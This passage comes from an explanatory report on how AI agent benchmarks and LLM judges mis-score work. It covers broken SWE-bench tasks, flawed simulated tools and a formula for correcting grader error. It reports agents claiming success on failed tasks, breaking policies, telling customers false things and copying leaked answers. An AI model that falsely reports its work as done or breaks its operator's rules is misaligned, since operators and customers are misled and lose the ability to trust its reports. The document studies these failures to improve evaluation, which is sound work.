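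In a second mode, the system reads records of agents' attempts as well as the task files. Only 53% of the major faults it found this way had also looked major from the files alone, so an auditor who reads a benchmark's tasks without looking at attempts will probably miss a lot.

When Wang and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed rank. Part of the rise could come from removing tasks that are merely hard, if the auditor mistook an agent's failure for a fault in the task. This seems to be a small problem on SWE-bench Verified, where reviewers confirmed 92% of 25 sampled findings.

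Correcting faulty questions can change a model's ranking a lot. Stanford University (2025) describes a method that looks for questions that unusually many models get wrong, has a language model assess them, and passes the suspicious ones to people. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the questions it flagged were in fact faulty. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-to-last to second place after the researchers revised the benchmark.

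### The two SWE-bench reversals

These faults are hard to remove, even for a well-funded company. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. Experienced software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems, with three independently reading each one, and kept 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* puts the remaining error rate at 5–10%.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task had not mentioned.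 A further 5.1% had other faults.

One of the overly strict tests comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to change the diagrams that Pylint draws. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original developer chose and that isn't in the task description. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests start. In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original developer fixed three separate problems at once. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

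The 59.4% found faulty is 82 of the 138 problems re-examined, so at least 16.4% of the 500-problem benchmark was faulty, even if the other 362 problems were all sound. That is well above Epoch AI's estimate. A model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would have scored at most 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Models did solve some of the faulty problems, however. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model had seen the solutions or related material in training.

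OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation, according to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026).

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter compared the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its own software environment, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classed 200 tasks (27.4% of all tasks) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they classed 249 (34.1% of all tasks) as broken. The two reviews agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases. OpenAI settled on an estimate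 that about 30% of all tasks are broken.

Some faults are tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asks for a single space where the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. Other tests are too loose. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

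OpenAI blames how the tasks in both benchmarks were collected. Developers wrote the original tests to check one change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and had no reason to allow for other solutions. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models, but it has not named a replacement for Pro.

The 30% may be too low, because the engineers reviewed only the tasks that the filter had flagged. Models can also pass some of the broken tasks. The best models' scores on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% to 34.1% of the tasks are broken, only 65.9% to 72.6% are sound, so at least 8 to 14 points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Loose tests would explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses or remembered solutions could explain more.

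OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome, since these benchmarks rank its products against competitors'. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on Pro and between 64 and 84 on other tests. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its conclusion without its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't easily check it.

Wang and colleagues' system also flagged the Pylint and SymPy tasks, without access to OpenAI's article. Datacurve, which has a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, to promote, took 30 tasks at random from Pro and had a language model judge whether each of ten systems' patches solved the problem. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Pro's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. The figures for DeepSWE were 1.1% and 0.3%.

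Outside reviewers often cannot reach a verdict on a benchmark. Epoch AI has begun to review other organisations' benchmarks, and as of October it had verified one, found three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### Agents that use a screen

Computer-use agents operate websites and desktop programs by clicking and typing, as a person would. Grading them is harder than grading code, because there are usually several ways to reach the goal and websites keep changing. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 published attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two AI models from different companies reviewed the full record of every attempt, including screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the attempts, including all those on which the AI models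 disagreed.

They concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the attempts, the grader failed an agent that had done what the task asked. In another 4.7%, no agent could have completed the task. For example, one task asked for a battery percentage on a simulated computer that had no battery.

The causes of wrong verdicts differed across the five benchmarks. WebArena's grader rejected acceptable work in 5 of 23 attempts, including one in which the agent had correctly listed the five posts the task asked for. AssistantBench, which sends agents to the live web, also had 5 wrong verdicts in 23 attempts, but these occurred because search engines returned errors or required proof that the visitor was human. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 attempts on WorkArena, which checks specific fields in a business database. The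 samples are too small to rank the benchmarks, although the WorkArena result suggests that checking stored records works well.

Reviewing attempts by eye is not very exact either. On the 104 attempts that everyone reviewed, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% for one AI model to 20.2% for one group of people. Without screenshots, one of the two AI models detected 8 grader errors instead of 14, and the other detected 6 instead of 10.

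Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they could not detect false passes, which occur in the same benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues found that faulty text matching made WebArena overestimate agents' performance by 5.2%, so its grader wrongly passes some attempts as well as wrongly failing others.

### Simulated tools that do not work as described

Faults in the software a grader relies on can also make it mark an attempt wrongly. Agent benchmarks usually replace real systems, such as a shop's payment service, with simulated ones. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, examined 34 simulated tools from four benchmarks. They listed what each tool should do according to its description, then checked what it did, usually by running it and comparing the stored data before and after. They confirmed defects in seven tools and a further fault in one benchmark's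 grading.

The clearest case is MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated patient records. When an agent sends a request to add something to a record, the software replies that the request "executed successfully" but does not change the record. The developers explained this deliberate simplification in their paper, but not in anything the agent reads.

The grader then treats the reply as evidence that the change took place. None of the 150 tasks that call for a change ends with a check of the record. The published success rates on these tasks, which run from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models, measure how often a model sent a request with the right content. The benchmark does not test whether an agent would notice that a request had not gone through.

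In τ²-bench, one tool adds mobile data to a customer's phone line. Its description requires the line to be active, but a programmer had disabled that check, so the tool also adds data to suspended lines and bills for it. To test whether the benchmark's grader would detect the error, Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 artificial attempts in which the agent suspends a line, adds data and then reactivates it. The grader passed all 1,120 attempts, but failed all of them once the tool was repaired.

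The defect may have had little effect on published scores, because none of the benchmark's own reference solutions tops up an inactive line, but nobody has measured how often real agents do. In AgentDojo, the one benchmark where Bellibatlu and colleagues covered every tool that changes data, at least 5 of 25 tools behaved differently from their descriptions. The real number could be higher, because their method missed 33 of the 44 defects they planted in working tools to test it.

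Repeating a test does not reveal this kind of fault, because the tool malfunctions in the same way each time. If the vendor's copy of the shop includes a payment function that only returns the message "refund issued", the refund agent can pass 500 tests without showing that it can issue a refund.

### Correcting a score for grader error

If an auditor knows how often a grader makes each error, simple algebra can correct the score. Let p be the true success rate and q the observed one. Let t be the true-pass rate, the share of correct attempts that the grader passes, and f the false-pass rate, the share of wrong attempts that it passes. The observed successes consist of correct attempts that passed and wrong attempts that passed:

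q = p × t + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

or, in words,

true rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a grader passes 80% of the refund agent's attempts, and a careful check shows that it passes 95% of correct attempts and 30% of wrong ones. The true success rate is then (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 76.9%. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 769 are correct and 231 are wrong. The grader passes 731 of the correct attempts and 69 of the wrong ones, for a total of 800. If the grader passes 50% of wrong attempts instead, the true success rate is (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 66.7%.

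The table gives the true rate for other combinations, still assuming that the grader passes 95% of correct attempts.

| Observed rate | 10% of wrong attempts pass | 30% pass | 50% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58.8% | 46.2% | 22.2% |
| 80% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 94.1% | 92.3% | 88.9% |

The correction can raise a score as well as lower it. A strong agent makes few wrong attempts for the grader to pass by mistake, so the correct attempts it rejects affect the score more. With a false-pass rate of 30%, the vendor's score of 90% would be too low. For a weak agent, most of the score can come from wrong attempts that a lenient grader passes.

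To estimate t and f, the auditor needs attempts whose correctness someone has established independently. It is often easier to start from the verdicts. If a is the share of passed attempts that turn out to be correct, and b the share of failed attempts that turn out to be correct, then

p = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose the auditor checks 100 of the vendor's 450 passes and finds 94 correct, then checks all 50 failures and finds 8 correct. The estimated share of all attempts that are correct is 0.90 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.16 = 86.2%.

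Published audits do not always make clear what their error rates are a share of, and misreading them leads to large mistakes. Dong and colleagues' 10.7% is a value of b, a share of failed attempts. If it held for an agent with an observed success rate of 60%, and there were no false passes, correcting the marks would add 4.3 points to the score. For an agent with an observed success rate of 20%, the correction would be 8.6 points, because more of its attempts are marked as failures.

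The error rates that VentureBeat reports for SWE-Bench Pro are also ambiguous. "Rejected correct implementations 24% of the time" seems to mean 24% of the correct patches, which would make t 76% and f 8.5%. With those rates, the top score of 80.3% would imply a true success rate of 106%, which is impossible. Either the percentages are shares of all the patches, or the rates, which come from 30 tasks and ten systems, do not hold for the top-scoring model on the full set.

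The second possibility is the correction's main weakness. A grader's error rates depend on the systems and tasks being graded, so an auditor who borrows them from another study may make the score less accurate. Two refund agents could both score 80%, but if the grader's false-pass rate were 30% for one and 50% for the other, their true success rates would be 76.9% and 66.7%. The rates could differ this way because a crude agent's mistakes tend to be obvious, while a more polished agent, or one whose developers trained it on similar tests, may make mistakes that look right to the grader.

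Changes in rankings suggest that error rates vary between systems. If t and f were the same for every system, the correction would change the scores but not their order, because a higher observed rate would always mean a higher true rate. But DeepSeek-R1 rose from third last to second after the correction. Zhu and colleagues also cite a study that corrected for inadequate tests in SWE-bench Verified and found that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong.

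The correction also magnifies uncertainty, because it divides any error in the observed rate by t − f. With t at 95% and f at 50%, a margin of 3 points either way becomes nearly 7. If a grader passes wrong attempts almost as often as correct ones, its verdicts contain too little information for any formula to recover the true rate.

Tasks that nobody could complete need different treatment. If 25 of the vendor's 500 requests refer to orders missing from the test database, the agent did fail to refund them, so correcting the grader's errors will not change those results. The auditor should remove those tasks and report how many there were. If all 25 had been counted as failures, the score becomes 450 out of 475, or 94.7%.

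Finally, the people who check the grader need better evidence than the grader had. If they read the same "refund issued" message without checking the payment records, they will agree with the grader on every attempt and estimate its error rate at zero.

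## Can a system's own report of success, or another model's verdict, be relied on?

When a shop's refund agent handles a new request, there is no reference answer or known goal state to check the result against, as there would be in a benchmark. The shop therefore tends to rely on the agent's closing message, or on a second AI model, usually called a judge, that reads the trajectory and decides whether the agent did the job.

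An agent's own report is weak evidence, because agents often report success on attempts that failed. A model judging the attempt can make the same mistake if it only reads the trajectory. Judges usually do better when they can inspect the end state, but their error rates vary so much that operators have to measure them on their own cases before relying on a judge.

### How often agents report success after failing

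An attempt is a false success if the agent says it completed the task but the end state shows that it did not. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) counted false successes in 9,876 public τ²-bench trajectories from eight models. Of the 1,730 attempts that the benchmark had scored as failures, 616 were false successes, which is 36% of failures and about 6% of all attempts. In another 753 failures, the agent admitted that it could not finish, asked whether to proceed, or passed the customer to a person. The other 361 were ambiguous.

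| Domain | Attempts | Failures | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | about 6% |

The shop instead needs to know what share of success reports are false. If all 8,146 successful attempts had ended with a report of success, 616 of the 8,762 reports, or 7%, would be false. The real share is probably higher, because some successful attempts end with a correct refusal or handover rather than a report of success.

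GPT-5.2 falsely reported success on 13% of its failures, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so on 79%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in these attempts it tended to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer can check independently whether a repair worked. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since only the telecom domain has this feature and it produced only 15 false successes. Telecom tasks differ in other ways too. Many of the phrases Advani searched for concern refunds, bookings and orders, which probably come up less often in phone repairs.

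Advani found a much higher rate on AppWorld, where agents write code to complete tasks in email, payment and other personal apps. When these agents finish, they write "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Among the 1,879 failures with such a report, the agents had reported success in 1,425 (75.8%).

That percentage leaves out most of the 8,190 attempts in the data. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs, with 4,680 attempts, because they write "success" whenever they finish. In the other two designs, 1,042 attempts stopped without a report. If those count as failures that the agent did not misreport, the share falls to 49%. But 71% of the success reports from these two designs were wrong (1,425 of 2,014). The models were old ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents.

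Agents also sometimes reach the goal but fail to report it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested embodied agents, which have to move around and act on their surroundings. It found that most of the remaining false reports of success came after partial progress, but that one model, InternVL3.5-38B, failed to report success in 201 of the 399 episodes in which it reached the goal.

### Whether a second model notices

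To test judges, Advani gave five models about 95 false successes and 105 real successes from τ²-bench. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each worked under five conditions:

- It read the whole trajectory.
- It read the trajectory without the agent's closing message.
- It worked through a checklist before answering.
- It saw only the customer's requests and the tool calls and results.
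- It went through the trajectory turn by turn.

Advani measured the results with AUROC (also called AUC), which here is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, scored 0.640. Given the task specification, including the benchmark's expected actions, it scored 0.632.

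Simple text classifiers did better. They count words and word pairs and learn which ones go with false success. They scored about 0.83 on tasks that were not in their training data.

Advani argues that judges mistake confident language for evidence. Regardless of the real outcome, three of the judges rated attempts that admitted failure as more likely to have failed than attempts with a confident closing message, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. When judges had to compare failed attempts that claimed success with failed attempts that admitted failure, their AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30. An unbiased judge would have scored about 0.5, because both groups had failed.

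This can't be the whole explanation, because deleting the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.576 to 0.640 and lowered DeepSeek-R1's. The judges apparently also had trouble telling from the rest of the record whether the agent had done what the customer needed.

### How well the finding holds up

The τ²-bench labels come from pattern matching. A failed attempt counts as a false success if the closing message contains a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been" and none such as "I cannot". A person who reviewed 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them. But the rule uses only the closing message and the benchmark's overall verdict, so an agent that truthfully reports a refund but gets another part of the request wrong gets the same label as one that falsely reports a refund.

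The labels also give the classifiers an advantage. Every false success contains one of the chosen phrases by definition, while real successes can end in any way, so a classifier could beat guessing by recognising the phrases without learning anything about outcomes. Advani removed the 30 most informative features and the score barely changed (0.940 to 0.939), but more than 1,800 features remained. A classifier that never saw the closing messages reached 0.924. This is better evidence, but the figure seems to come from a random split of the data, with the same tasks in both training and testing.

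On AppWorld, Advani reports scores of 0.54 for the best judge and 0.95 for a classifier, but this test compares failures that the agent reported as successes with failures that it reported as failures. A perfect judge would recognise both as failures and score about 0.5, so the low score doesn't show that the judges were bad. The classifier learned to predict whether the agent would report success or failure, but an operator can already read the agent's report in the database.

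Advani recommends using classifiers to choose attempts for people to review. When the classifier flagged the most suspicious 10% of attempts, it caught 72% of false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms. The best judge caught only 13%. But the published figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's test cases were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its cases would have caught at most about 22% of the false successes, so the comparison greatly exaggerates the classifier's lead.

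Classifiers also transfer badly. One trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored about 0.69. Another trained on 2024 models scored 0.73 on newer ones. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the score recovered to 0.83.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's headline, but one that still matters to an operator. Five judge models could barely tell confident false reports from real successes by reading text. All five models are now old, none could look at the database, and the study has one author.

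### Judges that can inspect the end state

Several newer studies let the judge use tools to check the system's work. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 labelled trajectories from 155 tasks in web search, data systems and office software. For the data and office tasks, the researchers replayed each attempt so that the judge could query the resulting files, database or application. They scored judges by F1, which combines precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. With tools, GPT-5 mini's score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on presentations but fewer than 2 on one type of database task. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, so a stronger model can partly make up for not having them.

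In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a judge for computer-use agents that treats the agent's closing message as a claim to check. The judge first explores the device to find where the application keeps its data. Then it lists the task's requirements and tests each one by reading files, databases or the screen. It accepts a requirement as met only if it has seen evidence in the device's state, and abstains if it can't decide. In one case, a user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two simpler judges passed the attempt, but the *VeriCUA* judge found the extra clips in the phone's media store.

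The table shows how often each method passed an attempt that the benchmark's own grader had failed.

| Benchmark | Judge that sees the final screenshot | Model-written checking script | Judge that inspects the state | Share of attempts the inspecting judge decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

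The inspecting judge rejected about 80% of false reports of completion. Sun and colleagues counted abstentions as rejections, which raises that figure but also increases the rejections of good work. On ScienceBoard, the judge accepted only 60% of real successes. On OSWorld, they attribute about 18 of the judge's 28 false passes to mistakes by the official grader, which would make the judge's real error rate lower.

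*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on recordings of people using computers, with a median length of 121 steps. The researchers recorded people carrying out pairs of similar requests, then swapped the instructions to create attempts that look competent but don't do what the user asked. Judges either received the whole recording at once or searched it with tools. On the 528 hardest items, GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and bad attempts) was 80.9% with tools and 68.6% without them. Qwen 3.6 27B did worse with tools, scoring 70.4% compared with 77.6%.

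Judges with similar overall accuracy can make very different errors. With tools, GPT-5.5 accepted 71.8% of the good attempts and 10.0% of the bad ones. Without tools, Qwen 3.6 27B accepted 93.8% of the good attempts and 38.5% of the bad ones. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time and these rates hold for its work, GPT-5.5's verdicts would put its success rate at 53% and Qwen's would put it at 77%.

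Some judges' verdicts closely match better evidence, such as human scores or a check of the files. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), three people scored a sample of attempts in 16 applications without seeing the judge's scores. The paper reports 97.0% agreement, and none of the 480 accepted attempts was a complete failure, although five were only partly successful. *No More, No Less* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether an agent had acted on a distracting instruction planted in its task. Its answers matched a check of the files in 95.3% of 814 trials. It probably helped that this question is much narrower than whether the agent completed the task.

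### Comparing the agent's claim with a new grade

Where a grader exists, an auditor can test the agent's report against a new grade instead of a judge's reading of the trajectory. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, do this in three steps:

1. A program searches the agent's final message for a claim of success.
2. The benchmark's own grader runs again on the files that the agent left behind.
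3. A fixed rule compares the two. If the agent claimed success and the new grade confirms a failure, the rule marks the claim as false. If the grader can't run again, the claim stays unconfirmed.

The second step matters because the recorded score may itself be wrong. On Terminal-Bench, 16 recorded passes from five models failed when Sediqin and colleagues ran the grader again. An auditor who compared the agents' claims with the original scores would have missed any false claims of success among those attempts, and could have blamed an agent for a grading error.

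They applied the method to 64 Terminal-Bench tasks. The last column in the table is based on the assumption that the agent also reported every real success, so the true share could be higher.

| Model | Failures after re-grading | Failures reported as successes | Share of failures | Minimum share of success reports that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 16 | 47.1% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 5 | 25.0% | 10% |
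| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51 | 32 | 62.7% | 71% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35 | 11 | 31.4% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 24 | 14 | 58.3% | 26% |

Both newer versions misreported fewer of their failures than their predecessors, but only the difference between the two GPT models is larger than statistical noise. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded on more tasks than either GPT model or Opus 5 but misreported more than half of its failures. This may be because a stronger agent's remaining mistakes are hard for it to notice.

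On a second benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, the same method found 55 false claims by Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 97 professional tasks, and 4 by the newer Sonnet 5.5. More than half of Sonnet 4.6's false claims were of a less serious, "soft" kind, typically a statement that every check had passed when the agent's own numbers fell short. In "hard" cases, the agent reported its work as verified despite a concrete defect, such as a missing file. A judge reviewed the claims that the rule had marked as false and classified them as soft or hard by majority vote. It could also drop a claim if the agent's words did not contradict what had happened.

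The method shows that a report was false, but not whether the agent had any indication of that. If the test wrongly rejects correct work, the method also counts an accurate report as false. On Terminal-Bench, people checked by hand every claim counted as false and confirmed that all of them were.

These rates are more useful to a buyer than the broader honesty and safety findings in system cards, the safety reports developers publish with new models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That category covers much more than false reports of completion, so a shop can't use the result to work out how often Astra will say "refund issued" when no refund exists. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than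 other recent Claude models because it more often follows instructions to state things it knows to be false, which is a different problem from an agent wrongly believing it has finished.

### When a model's verdict is usable

A judge's verdict is usable if the judge inspects the end state and its operator has measured its false-positive and false-negative rates on human-labelled cases. *Skill Coverage* (2026) follows a sensible order for checking a judge against human labels, although its judge labels how agents behaved rather than whether they succeeded. Two people first label the same sample independently to find out whether the criteria are clear enough. The judge then labels that sample. The researchers compare the results before they finalize the prompt and evidence format and apply the judge to everything else.

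A high overall rate of agreement doesn't show that a judge catches failures. A judge that approved every attempt in Advani's τ²-bench data would agree with the benchmark 82% of the time and catch no failures. Random sampling also turns up few false success reports. If 7% of success reports are false, a random sample of 200 will contain about 14, too few to estimate how many the judge misses. The shop can add attempts that look suspicious, such as those flagged by a text classifier, as long as it weights the results to reflect how common such attempts are.

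The people who label the sample also need access to the end state. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) found that annotators reading agents' records agreed only slightly better than chance on whether an agent had verified its work (0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement). Labels in published datasets can be wrong too. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 attempts from AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent records with human labels, and found 8 that had been wrongly labeled as passes.

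The measured error rates apply to one judge and one kind of work, so the shop should repeat the check when it changes either model, its refund policy or the software the agent uses. The shop can also compare the refunds the agent reports with billing records, as a participant in Intercom's forum suggested, which will catch invented refunds more cheaply than any model. It can then use the judge mainly for questions that need interpretation, such as whether a customer's photograph shows damage the policy covers, and have staff decide the cases the judge can't settle.

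## When does a correct result fail to count as success?

Even when a reliable grader confirms that the refund agent paid the right amount to the right customer, the agent may have broken the shop's rules. It did so in 50 of the 700 logged requests that ended in the correct state. A corrupt success is an attempt that reaches the required end state but breaks rules the agent was bound to follow.

An agent can also reach a correct result without using the ability that the test is meant to measure. If a vendor tests a refund agent on old requests, and the test database still contains staff notes on how each one was settled, the agent can copy the answer instead of applying the refund policy. Reading the notes doesn't break any rules and the refund is correct, but the result doesn't show that the agent can handle new requests, which won't have notes.

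### Checking what the agent did and said

Comparing databases cannot reveal a skipped identity check or a false statement to the customer. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, developed a method called Procedure-Aware Evaluation to find such faults. It divides an agent's actions into reading (retrieving information), writing (changing records) and communicating (sending messages), and then makes four checks:

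- Policy compliance: the agent's actions follow the rules.
- Policy faithfulness: what the agent says about the rules is true.
- Execution consistency: the agent did what it says it did, and says what it did.
- Data faithfulness: the facts it reports match the data it retrieved.

Suppose a customer wants to move a $200 flight, under a policy that charges $50 for changes made more than 24 hours after booking. An agent that quotes the fare as $150 fails on data faithfulness, and one that quotes the wrong fee fails on policy faithfulness. An agent that changes the flight before the customer agrees fails on policy compliance, and one that deducts the $50 and then reports that there was no fee fails on execution consistency.

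Cao and colleagues add two checks on service: whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered their questions. Each check scores 1 or 0, and so does the benchmark's own verdict, U. The stricter verdict is the product:

U′ = U × compliance × policy faithfulness × consistency × data faithfulness × wishes × questions

A single failed check therefore cancels the success.

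Three models were tested on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with four trials per task. The successes in the table are those that met τ-bench's own criterion.

| Model | Domain | Reported success | Success with all checks passed | Share of successes that failed a check | Success in all four trials | The same, with all checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
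| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of reported successes failed at least one check, and no model completed more than 24% of tasks compliantly in all four trials. In retail, Mistral had a higher success rate than Kimi, but Kimi ranked higher after the checks.

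Many of the violations were false statements rather than forbidden actions. In the airline domain, untrue claims about the policy or the data made up about 35% of GPT-5's violations, 65% of Kimi's and 55% of Mistral's. Such claims can do harm. Kimi told one customer that a flight left at 5 p.m. when it left at 11 p.m. Another customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, which showed regular membership, but still described the customer as a Gold member in its handoff summary to a human colleague. The colleague might well have approved compensation that the customer wasn't owed, but τ-bench gave full marks because the database had not changed.

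### How far the 27–78% can be trusted

An AI judge, GPT-5, made most of these decisions. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 airline successes it had flagged and confirmed 124 of them. Counting only the confirmed cases lowers the airline rates slightly, to about 25% for GPT-5, 35% for Kimi and 75% for Mistral.

The evidence for retail is weaker. If Cao and colleagues ran all 115 retail tasks, their published rates imply nearly 500 flagged successes, and nobody reviewed all of those by hand. In a random sample of 150 of the judge's findings, 89.3% held up. Neither check looked for violations the judge missed, so the true rates could also be higher. The judge, GPT-5, also evaluated its own work, which came out best. A second judge from another company would show whether GPT-5 judged its own work too leniently.

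The definition of a violation matters more than these errors. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) used a language model to extract every explicit rule from an agent's instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one rule in 48 (83%) of 58 runs that earned a perfect score on τ²-bench. But the most common violation was sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which few customers would mind.

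In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) used a much narrower definition. They turned an airline's policy into code that lists what an agent has to look up before it changes a record, then searched the trajectory for that lookup or an equivalent one. Among successful runs that changed data, 8% to 17% lacked a required lookup, depending on the model. In one example, a customer says they booked this morning, and the agent cancels the flight under a 24-hour rule without checking the date, so the result is correct only because the customer told the truth.

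Rabinovich and colleagues did not check what agents told customers or whether they asked for confirmation, which probably explains much of the difference between their narrower figure and Cao and colleagues' rates. Rabinovich and colleagues also estimate that policy violations cause about a quarter of the failures on the airline tasks, so comparing databases catches many forbidden changes.

Other benchmarks include the rules in the success criterion from the start. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) reported that three web agents completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a policy. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) has 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions, such as a record that the agent must not alter. Agents respected all the prohibitions in 91.2% of 2,640 trials but met the full criterion in only 66.8%. In most of the failures (644 of 876), the agent broke no prohibition but left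 part of the work undone. A high compliance rate is therefore little use by itself, since an agent that does nothing would score 100%.

Most policies also require certain steps, in addition to prohibiting actions. *MANTRA* (2026), which uses programs to check compliance, attributes 76% of failed checks to steps that the agent skipped. Agents tended to act without first doing the lookups that the manual requires. Software around the model can reduce these omissions. On telecom tasks, a standard agent reached the right outcome and passed every procedural check in 17.5% of runs, compared with 56.2% for *PolicyGuide* (2026), which guides the agent through the whole workflow.

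### Answers that the agent already had or found

A model can answer correctly without having the ability a test is meant to measure if its training data included the test questions or their solutions. This is called contamination, and OpenAI used it to explain GPT-5.2's success on SWE-bench tasks that should have been almost impossible. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data, so they have to infer contamination from results like these.

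Agents with web access can also find answers during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of leak, in order of severity: information about the benchmark, the context of a question, and the answer itself. They found that such leaks were widespread on six public benchmarks and raised scores by up to 4%.

Finding a leaked page in an agent's search history shows that the agent could have used it, but not that its score depended on it. The agent might have answered correctly anyway. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, test for dependence with an experiment called AcquaBench. A model answers each question under three conditions:

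- CLEAN: it has only the information that the benchmark allows.
- GOLD: it can also find a source that states the correct answer.
- SHAM: it can find the same source with a wrong answer of the same type and similar length.

For one question, the model had to name the screenwriter of Alain Resnais's second film. Without help, it answered wrongly. It answered correctly when a source credited Alain Robbe-Grillet, but when the source gave a wrong name, the model repeated it.

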